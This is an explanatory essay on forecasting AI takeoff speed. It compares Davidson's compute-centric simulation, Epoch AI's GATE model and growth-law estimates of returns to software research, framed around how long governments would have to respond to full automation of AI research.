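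In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered defining takeoff speed as the time economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. This would be easy to measure, but he decided against it because output could lag far behind AI's abilities. A government could reasonably treat a year of 10% growth as proof that it should already have acted, but it would need to start its response based on earlier evidence from inside the AI companies.

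## Compute-centric simulations of takeoff

Economic statistics would show a takeoff too late, so forecasters have tried to calculate its length from the inputs to AI research. Davidson's 2023 simulation, published by Open Philanthropy, estimates the gap in effective compute between his two milestones, 20% and 100% automation of cognitive tasks, and then how quickly companies would close it.

### How Davidson's model works

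The model starts with a guess about how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson adapted the guess from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimate on the human brain. His median is 10³⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, using 2020 algorithms. That is about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run he knew of, which used about 3 × 10²⁴.

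He then guessed how much less training compute an AI would need to do only 20% of the tasks. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap, and put it at 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). By these estimates, an AI trained on 10³² effective operations could do 20% of cognitive tasks, and one trained on 10³⁶ could do them all.

The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude is weak, and different pieces of it support different estimates. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders. Human brains suggest a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so by a very speculative extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120. A model ten times larger might need only 10 to 100 times the training computation,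 or one to two orders. But this comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, which could let it automate 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson concluded that anything from one to eight orders was plausible.

The speed of crossing depends on three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson first ignored any help from AI and expected effective compute to grow by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A company could also gain about one order by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run. A gap of four orders would then leave three to cross at 0.4 a year, which takes about eight years. A gap of two would leave one, which takes two and a half years, so halving the gap cuts the time by about two thirds.

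In the full simulation, Davidson assumed that investors and governments "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, the resources people put into chip research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and those put into software research by 25% instead of 20%. When he modelled this human investment in more detail, including its bottlenecks, the interval was about 12 years.

### What AI labour adds

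AI shortens the interval by doing research itself. If AI can do a share x of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and Davidson's formula puts the resulting increase in research work between two limits:

smallest increase = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

largest increase = 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

The smallest applies when AI only matches human output on the tasks it takes over. The largest applies when companies can run unlimited AI workers on those tasks, so the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's guess about how severe that bottleneck is.

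| Share of tasks AI can do | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | About 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort, because ideas get harder to find. Davidson fitted equations to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. For chips, each doubling of spending had produced about five doublings of operations per dollar. He also assumed that some research tasks need equipment or experiments that neither people nor AI can replace, so even unlimited AI labour has a limited effect.

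With AI labour included, the simulated interval falls from 12 years to about five. Davidson gives a calculation that reproduces the drop. Let x now stand for the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do, and suppose AI's help makes progress 1/x times as fast. Without that help, going from x = 0.8 to zero takes 0.8 units of time. With it, the same progress takes 0.8² ÷ 2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times as fast. Dividing 12 years by 2.5 gives 4.8 years.

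The same calculation shows how unevenly the time falls within a five-year takeoff.

| AI can do | Time this stage takes |
|---|---|
| 20% to 60% of tasks | 45 months |
| 60% to 80% | 11 months |
| 80% to 100% | 4 months |

An institution that needs 13 months to respond would finish two months before full automation if it started when AI could do 60% of tasks, but nine months after full automation if it started at 80%.

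### The results in 2023

Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time. The median interval fell again, from five years to about three. One reason is that the gap cannot be wide if full automation needs little computation, so the typical gap in these runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four. Another reason is that the runs allowed for AI automating its own research before other work.

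His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, reduce the result to one division:

3.5 orders of magnitude ÷ 1.3 orders a year ≈ 3 years

Over the previous decade, effective compute in the largest training runs had grown by about one order of magnitude a year. Davidson expected spending to grow more slowly as companies ran into limits on budgets and chips, but he also expected help from AI to double the rate of progress in both chips and algorithms. In his fast case, the gap is one order of magnitude and effective compute grows by two orders a year, so crossing the gap takes six months. In his slow case, the gap is eight orders and effective compute grows by half an order a year, so crossing it takes 16 years.

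The full results are similarly spread out. All are conditional on full automation arriving by 2100. The last column uses a lower requirement for full automation, with a median of about 10³¹ operations.

| Share of runs that are shorter | Whole economy, years | AI software and chip research, years | Whole economy, lower requirement, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
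| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 |

By interpolation, a 13-month response would take longer than the whole interval in about one run in six, or nearly one in three with the lower requirement.

Davidson adjusted these numbers to make his own forecast. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also made takeoffs about 30% longer in general to allow for delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving staff to new work. The median stayed at three years because the two changes roughly cancel there.

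The simulation is less informative about what happens after full automation, though Davidson guessed that superintelligence would more likely than not follow within 12 months. In a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes a calculation behind this kind of estimate. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If a doubling is 100 times harder by the time AI reaches human level, it will take 4 million researcher-years. A company that trained its AI on 10³² operations over four months, and then used a tenth of that computing power for research, could run about 100 million copies. They would finish the work in about two weeks, rounded up to a month in the calculation.

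Two weeks is the time for one doubling, and it assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without waiting for experiments. Davidson did not change his estimate after accounting for such delays.

### Which assumptions matter most

Davidson varied each assumption between a cautious and an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. These seven assumptions changed the interval most, in order of importance.

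| Assumption | Change that shortens the interval |
|---|---|
| Computation that full automation requires | Less |
| Effective-compute gap between 20% and 100% | Smaller |
| Loss of efficiency when many researchers work in parallel | Smaller |
| Returns to software research | Higher |
| Ease of automating AI research compared with other work | Greater |
| Delay to research from tasks AI can't yet do | Less |
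| Extent to which longer thinking can replace extra training | Greater |

The requirement for full automation matters most because a low one shortens the interval in two ways. It leaves less room for a wide gap, and it means the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so companies could grow the run quickly by taking a larger share.

Alexander tried different settings in the interactive version of the model and found it easy to move the date of full automation but hard to prevent progress from accelerating. He could prevent the acceleration by making extra researchers almost useless, which he thought didn't match what economists observe. The model's preset of cautious values also prevented it. Most settings of the model therefore produce an acceleration, but its length depends heavily on the two quantities at the top of the table,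 for which Davidson had the least direct evidence.

### Objections and replies

Alexander called every number in the model an educated guess at best and a wild guess at worst. He also suspected that people who build AI forecasts adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable. He worried less about this with the three-year interval, because there was no popular figure for it to match. Davidson handles the uncertainty by reporting a wide range of outcomes. The median is therefore a poor basis for planning, and a policymaker should also consider the short end of the range.

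The code also calculates the requirements for low levels of automation from the size of the gap, which gives odd results. Suppose someone learns that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than Davidson thought, but still thinks AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² operations. The requirement for 5% automation should stay the same, but in the model it falls to about a twelfth of what it was. Making the hardest tasks harder therefore makes investors wake up about two and a half years earlier. Keeping the lower requirements fixed lengthens the takeoff in this example from 8.6 years to 11. Davidson argues that if tasks are spread out above the 20% mark, they are probably spread out below it too. This is a sensible default, but it fails when new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks.

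A similar problem affects his claim that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner. In the model, a wide gap means useful AI arrives early and has longer to help with research. But takeoff could also be slow because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, in which case AI would help less with research and full automation could come later.

Davidson himself lists other omissions. The model does not treat training data separately, though scarce data could slow a takeoff and data produced cheaply by AI could speed one up. It also leaves out delays in deploying AI, which he expects to matter less in AI research than elsewhere. And it assumes steady improvement. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump around human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, whereas some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where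 Yudkowsky works, think a sudden jump is much more likely. Alexander adds that an entirely new method could arrive at any time, whatever the amount of computation, which the model cannot represent.

In chess, Go and draughts, AI took decades to progress from matching weak human players to matching the best, which is an argument for a slower takeoff. Davidson replies that those projects had less money and no help from AI, and that the people paid to play a game span a much narrower range of ability than all players do. The comparison still gives some reason to doubt that AI would cross the human range on most economically valuable tasks in under ten years.

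### GATE and the choice of investment

Davidson called his treatment of investment "hacky" because he chose how fast spending would grow after wake-up. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) calculates the spending instead. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary capital such as factories, in whatever way benefits a typical household most over time. The planner therefore invests heavily before AI earns much, in anticipation of later gains.

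The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), borrows Davidson's gap but spreads automation evenly across it:

share of tasks automated = starting share + (1 − starting share) × (orders of magnitude crossed ÷ size of gap)

In GATE, if the gap is four orders of magnitude and the starting share of tasks automated is close to zero, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of tasks. AI automates 20% of tasks after 0.8 orders of magnitude, leaving 3.2 before it automates all of them. Davidson measures his four orders of magnitude from 20% to 100%, so the same gap gives a shorter takeoff in GATE if effective compute grows equally fast.

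Software improves according to an equation of the kind economists use for research in general:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × (software efficiency)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here θ sets the basic productivity of research and λ sets how much extra spending helps. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Chip efficiency follows the same form, and progress in both slows as they approach a fixed ceiling.

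The equation's input is money, regardless of whether people or AI do the research. AI can therefore speed up research in GATE only by enlarging the economy, which gives the planner more to spend. Davidson's model includes this effect but also counts AI systems as extra researchers, the mechanism most likely to produce a very short takeoff. This makes GATE a weaker guide to the shortest possible window for intervention, but it models physical constraints more carefully. Factories for advanced chips take roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production, and GATE makes rapid expansion of the chip stock disproportionately expensive.

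In GATE's simulations, investment in computing can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out. Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year, and the gains arrive over roughly a decade. Epoch AI warns against treating these results as precise predictions. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately spends 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on AI development. Epoch AI lists this among the model's unrealistic results.

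In an optional setting, the planner doesn't know whether automation will reach 100% of tasks or level off earlier. The possible paths are identical until one levels off, so when AI can do 40% of tasks, the planner can't tell a path that stops at 50% from one that reaches 100%. Officials watching a real takeoff could have the same difficulty.

### What newer data do to the forecast

Both computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model predicted full automation in 2040 with its original settings, and with newer data its median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. The AI Futures Project now prefers to estimate the requirement for human-level AI by extending trends in AI's performance on coding tasks, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

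Faster software progress tends to shorten takeoff, although an earlier date does not necessarily mean a shorter one. Davidson deliberately assumed that software efficiency was doubling only every 2.5 years, although most measurements gave one to two years. In his calculation without AI labour, human investment reduces the doubling time to about 2.2 years after wake-up, and the last three orders of magnitude take about seven and a half years. If software efficiency doubled every year instead, they would take a little over five years.

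Early spending lengthens the interval, because companies that expand their training runs before AI can do 20% of tasks use up some of the easy growth that would otherwise have shortened it. Davidson's model put wake-up around 2034, which Alexander already considered much too late when he reviewed it. In 2023, Davidson thought the largest run could still increase its share of the world's chips by three to four orders of magnitude, but he expected only one to two to remain by 2030. Having less room to grow limits how much the interval can shrink, but early spending also makes the interval start sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

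## How returns to software research set the length of the window

Once AI can do all AI research, the length of the window depends mainly on how much each software improvement helps AI find the next one. Davidson's 2023 simulation covers this stage only roughly. Most recent estimates start from the kind of equation that GATE uses for software, with research effort in place of money.

### The growth law

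dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. As in GATE, λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, like GATE's φ, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the first factor disappears, so a team of fixed size improves software by the same absolute amount every month. That amount is a shrinking percentage of the total, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

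Full automation changes this because the team no longer has a fixed size. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, E = kA, and substituting this into the law gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). Each time software doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

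In plain terms, r is how many times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1.4, doubling the effort makes software about 2.6 times as good, which provides 2.6 times as many AI researchers, more than enough for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.7, software becomes only 1.6 times as good, so each round is slower than the last. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, used this reasoning in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

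### The 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues used this law to work out their figure of 17 months from full automation to progress at ten times today's pace. They took λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had made for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold speed-up needs about 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine. For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, the time in which software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of training. The total is:

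4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The first five doublings take 14 months, and the last four take about three months. An institution that needed 13 months to respond, and started on the day of full automation, would finish about four months before progress reached the tenfold pace. By the time it finished, software would have doubled four times and progress would be about three times as fast as at the start.

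The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace, as if replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones would not immediately speed up progress.

### How the interval changes with r

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good, equivalent to roughly three years of growth in effective compute at the recent rate. The table shows how long ten doublings take if β is 1, for two lengths of the first doubling.

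| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Ten doublings if the first takes 4.5 months | Ten doublings if the first takes 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 132% | 211 months | 70 months |
| 0.8 | 115% | 91 months | 30 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | 45 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 87% | 26 months | 9 months |
| 1.4 | 76% | 17 months | 6 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | 10 months | 3 months |

Much of the debate about takeoff concerns whether r is above or below 1, but a small difference on either side of 1 would matter little to a government planning a response. Ten doublings of software quality take 39 months at r = 1.05 and 53 months at r = 0.95. The difference becomes enormous in the long run. At r = 1.05, software quality in the equation reaches infinity after about 11 years, while at r = 0.95 it doubles only about 20 times in that period and never reaches infinity. The time to a fixed gain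 changes smoothly as r passes 1, but it changes a lot over a wider range. Going from 1.0 to 1.4 cuts it by more than half, and going from 1.0 to 0.6 makes it almost five times as long.

The times in every row scale with the length of the first doubling, so if it takes a third as long, all ten doublings do too. With a first doubling of 1.5 months, a 13-month response would be too slow at r = 1.2 and would finish with only two months to spare at r = 1.0, where progress does not accelerate. A policymaker therefore needs to know how big the initial jump in speed will be at least as much as whether r is above 1.

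The value of r doesn't determine the speed of acceleration either, because that depends on the difference between λ and β, which can vary widely among pairs with the same ratio. The next table uses Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 throughout.

| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
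| 0.60 | 0.43 | 89% | 37 months |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 94% | 72 months |

The top row's λ of 1.40 is unusual because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the standard theory, in which λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. Rapid growth in the stock of chips may have inflated the estimates. If λ is really 1 or less, the tenfold pace is at least 23 months away instead of 17, unless full automation immediately brings a large jump in speed.

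### Forethought's simulation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate that jump along with the rest in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their scenario begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Its stock of chips stays fixed. Nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or check whether it is legal, so the results describe how fast events would move if people did nothing to slow them.

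Three quantities drive the model.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Labour is 900 times as abundant, but the initial speed-up is far smaller because research also needs experiments. Five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Half of recent progress came from software, so Davidson and Houlden inferred that software progress would be 10 times as fast. The same researchers' estimates of the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a 28-fold speed-up, and a simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker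 AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

The estimate of r starts from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision and ends at 1.2 after a series of judgement calls, one of which temporarily raised it to 4. The estimate of the distance to the limits is even more speculative. It rests on comparing the computation needed to train such an AI with the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs while growing up, and then guessing how much better than a brain a learning system could be. A learning system might do better because, for example, a person sees very little data for the size of their brain and spends much of their time learning things unrelated to AI research.

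Like Davidson's 2023 simulation, this one uses the Monte Carlo method, running many times with randomly drawn inputs. The inputs come from the ranges above, and λ from 0.15 to 0.6. Each run simulates successive doublings of software. The first doubling takes three months, the assumed recent doubling time, divided by the initial speed-up. Each later doubling is shorter than the one before if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden also reduce r by a fixed amount at every doubling so that it reaches zero at the limits of software. Starting from the median of 1.2, r falls below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings to those limits, and progress then slows. The results are the share of runs in which a given amount of progress happens within a period of a given length.

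| AI progress, in years at the recent rate | Fits into one year or less | Fits into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden estimate, rounding to one significant figure, that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. They compare three years of progress with the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

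The feedback loop has little effect on the one-year figures. Three years of overall progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress, since chips contribute nothing. About 60% of the draws start at six times the old pace or more, and about 17% start at 20 times or more, so a constant speed-up with no feedback would give nearly the same one-year results. Feedback matters more over four months. A constant speed-up would fit three years of progress into that period in about 21% of draws, compared with 41% in the simulation. The one-year results therefore depend heavily on the survey answers and other guesses behind the initial speed-up, while the chance of a very short window depends more on r.

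The simulation's designers call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes smooth progress, so it leaves out the possibility that a radically new kind of AI appears or that current methods stop working. It also assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has so far. It holds the stock of chips fixed, which is conservative because companies would probably keep buying them. In another version, the speed-up builds over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%, probably because this version starts further from the limits of software and with a higher r.

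### Time between generations

The growth law treats progress as continuous, so every improvement starts helping with research at once. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can help. Ord calls this delay the generation time and argues that it determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

An equation can produce infinite progress in a finite time only if the loop runs infinitely many times. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they design, and each new generation of chips is twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, and infinitely many generations are finished by the end of year four. But if each generation must take at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period,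 and since each adds a finite amount, total progress is finite. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely.

Growth can keep accelerating without ever approaching a vertical line, so removing the infinity doesn't make it harmless. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and others, separates the two outcomes and reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In the simple growth law, any r above 1 produces both acceleration and a vertical line. Ord shows that once generations take time, acceleration without a vertical line is the normal result.

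Suppose, for example, that a company deploys a new research model every three months, about the length of a large training run today, and that improvements don't help with research until the next model arrives. As in the earlier table, β is 1 and software initially improves fast enough to double in 4.5 months if each gain helped with research immediately.

| r | Ten doublings if improvements help at once | Ten doublings with a new model every three months |
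|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45 months | 55 months |
| 1.2 | 26 months | 37 months |
| 1.4 | 17 months | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 10 months | 19 months |

The delay adds about ten months in every row. At r = 1.9, an institution that needs 13 months to respond would run out of time without the delay, but would have six months to spare with it. However, the jumps between models get bigger. At r = 1.4, the first new model is 1.4 times as good as the one it replaces, and the ninth is 3.7 times as good. Regulators who learn by watching each release would have as much time between releases as before, but each new model would be a bigger step beyond the ones they had already seen.

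A company could avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model with further training instead of building a new one, or by using part of its software progress to shorten training runs. Forethought models the second option by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one extra doubling of software each time. Applying this assumption to Chan and colleagues' numbers delays the tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23, and the training run has to shrink from three months to nine days. The assumption hardly changes Forethought's own results, because a typical accelerating case in that model already needs about five doublings of software for each doubling of pace.

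Ord also explains why measuring r during a takeoff couldn't tell observers whether growth will eventually become infinite. That depends on the whole future path, and weak returns at one stage can give way to strong ones later. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but near that threshold the result is extremely sensitive to small differences, and measures of AI ability are rough. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which are much easier to measure. He adds that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, since at ten times the human pace, AI would advance by a decade's worth of progress every year.

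### Whether more copies mean more research

The step from software quality to research effort, E = kA, is the weakest part of the growth law. It works well if better software means more copies of the same AI. If better software instead means more capable AI, the model needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth, and Chan and colleagues call theirs potentially questionable.

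*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from the earlier point that many mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. It splits A into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Improvements in AI efficiency and capability cannot make up for each other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with very little compute, but the pace of research is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the total supply of research labour stops growing. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both, and the lower return determines how fast it happens.

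Tadepalli estimates each as a ratio of growth rates. Efficiency has been growing at about 0.92 a year (on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 is one doubling) and research staff at about 0.86:

efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, which has been growing at 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that every doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do, which corresponds to a factor of 1.31. The last number he needs is 0.39, which reflects how badly research stalls when some tasks lag behind:

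capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The return for capability is therefore well above the threshold of 1, and the return for efficiency is only just above it. In 200,000 random draws from the plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49%, only capability's in 37%, only efficiency's in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His firmer findings are that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws, and that learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Existing estimates of that rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

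If r is 1.07 in the earlier sensitivity table, with β = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, ten doublings take about 37 months, more than twice as long as at r = 1.4. An institution would then have time for a 13-month response and a second attempt if the first failed.

However, Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks. It is therefore better suited to the years before AI takes over research entirely than to the period that Chan and colleagues and Forethought study. The model also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, and it leaves out the computing power that experiments need. A shortage of computing power could hold back progress even if both returns were above 1.

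Tadepalli also concludes that a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency gains. At his central estimate, it would need to lower the efficiency returns by only about 6%. But that estimate could easily be wrong. If the true returns are 2, the same cut leaves them at 1.9, so it would not prevent an explosion.

### Limits on working in parallel

There may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, even if they are all identical and highly capable. The growth law allows for duplication through λ, but it assumes that doubling the workforce raises the pace by the same proportion whether there are a thousand researchers or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues against this assumption, based on a July 2026 paper by Philip Trammell on how far companies can divide research into parallel work. Analysts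 usually infer from past growth rates whether the loop will explode. A limit on parallel work is another parameter, so a high r measured on a few thousand human researchers may not apply to millions of AI ones.

The effect could be large. Suppose r is 1.4, and extra research labour stops helping once the workforce is 32 times its starting size. The first five doublings still take about 14 months. After that, the company progresses as if its workforce were fixed, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and all ten take about 72 months instead of 17. If the first AI workforce already exceeds the limit, adding more AI workers doesn't help at all.

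This example is deliberately harsh. A company could use better software to make its AI researchers think faster instead of running more of them, which would speed up research even when the steps have to happen in order. The company could also make them more capable, though experiments and training runs would still take time.

### When the stock of chips also grows

All these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed. This assumption is reasonable for a window of a few months, but over several years it understates progress, especially when r is below 1.

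If research effort depends on both software and chips, E = kAC, where C is the number of chips, then for r below 1 the pace of software progress settles at a steady rate:

growth of software = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth of chips

At r = 0.8, software grows four times as fast as the stock of chips. If a company doubles its chips every year, its software would therefore double every three months, which is faster than today. At r = 0.6, its software would settle at one doubling every eight months. Ten doublings at that rate would take less than seven years, compared with almost 18 years if the stock of chips were fixed. A company that keeps buying chips can therefore make fast progress for years without r rising above 1.

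AI could also speed up hardware research. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis of software and hardware research together, in which Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek found that automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. The hardware loop is slower than the software loop, so it would mostly affect the later years of a takeoff.

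## Measured returns to software research and the compute constraint

Economists estimate r from the years when people did the research. They compare how fast AI software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. If both grew at steady rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Software efficiency usually means the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If that requirement halves every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, software efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of researchers, so r is 2.

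### Estimates from three fields of AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, although Chan and colleagues say the count was of distinct authors. Because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software in each field, they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

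The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The table shows what the 90% intervals imply for the window, assuming, as in the earlier sensitivity table, that β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Field | 90% interval for r | Ten doublings at the low end | Ten doublings at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 | 122 months | 8 months |
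| Reinforcement learning | 0.380 to 2.708 | 608 months | 6 months |
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 | 37 months | 6 months |

The interval for reinforcement learning is consistent with anything from six months to fifty years. The interval for language models is entirely above 1, so if it is right, progress would accelerate after full automation. But a government still couldn't tell from it whether a 13-month response would finish two years early or seven months late.

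The individual exponents are even less certain than r. One average growth rate per field is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and the estimates of λ are above 1, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope the ratio is more reliable than either exponent, but the length of the window also depends on the individual exponents.

Ho and Whitfill also measured effort more directly, using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, its research computing power grew at about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. Computing took up about two thirds of the research budget, so total effort grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which gives an r of roughly 0.96, half the paper-based estimate for language models. At that r, ten doublings would take over four years instead of ten months.

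### An earlier reading of the evidence

Forethought's March 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, drew on older estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. For computer vision, the central value was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other kinds of software gave:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard way of finding the best use of limited resources
- 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning
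- 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once

Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year when handling large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

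They raised the range to between 1 and 4 to include improvements missing from the measurements, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because a software explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. On the same assumptions as before, ten doublings would take 28 years at 0.5 and nine months at 2. Both adjustments are judgement calls. The agreement with Ho and Whitfill is not independent confirmation, since both rely on Epoch AI's approach of comparing efficiency gains with research output.

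Eth and Davidson show that an r below 1 could still leave institutions short of time. Suppose r is 0.7 and software initially doubles in a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as good within ten months. An institution that takes 13 months to respond would finish after that improvement had already happened.

### Which way the errors push r

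Counting papers or authors could make the estimate of r too low or too high, because the count can miss some of the people responsible for the progress. Language models borrowed some of their methods from computer vision, for example, but a count of language researchers leaves out the vision researchers. If the missing researchers grew in number more slowly than the counted ones, the count exaggerates the growth of effort and r looks too low; if they grew faster, r looks too high. Ho and Whitfill think r is likely to be too low in estimates that use only AI companies, because academic research has probably grown more slowly. If effort in the OpenAI calculation grew at 0.8 a year instead of 1.15, r would be 1.4 instead of 0.96.

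Growth in computing power makes estimates of r too high. Some methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring much larger gains when developers use a lot of computing power. Estimates that credit all of this progress to researchers therefore include progress that more chips made possible. Researchers may also have found the easiest improvements each time a new scale of computing became available, which could not happen with a fixed stock of chips.

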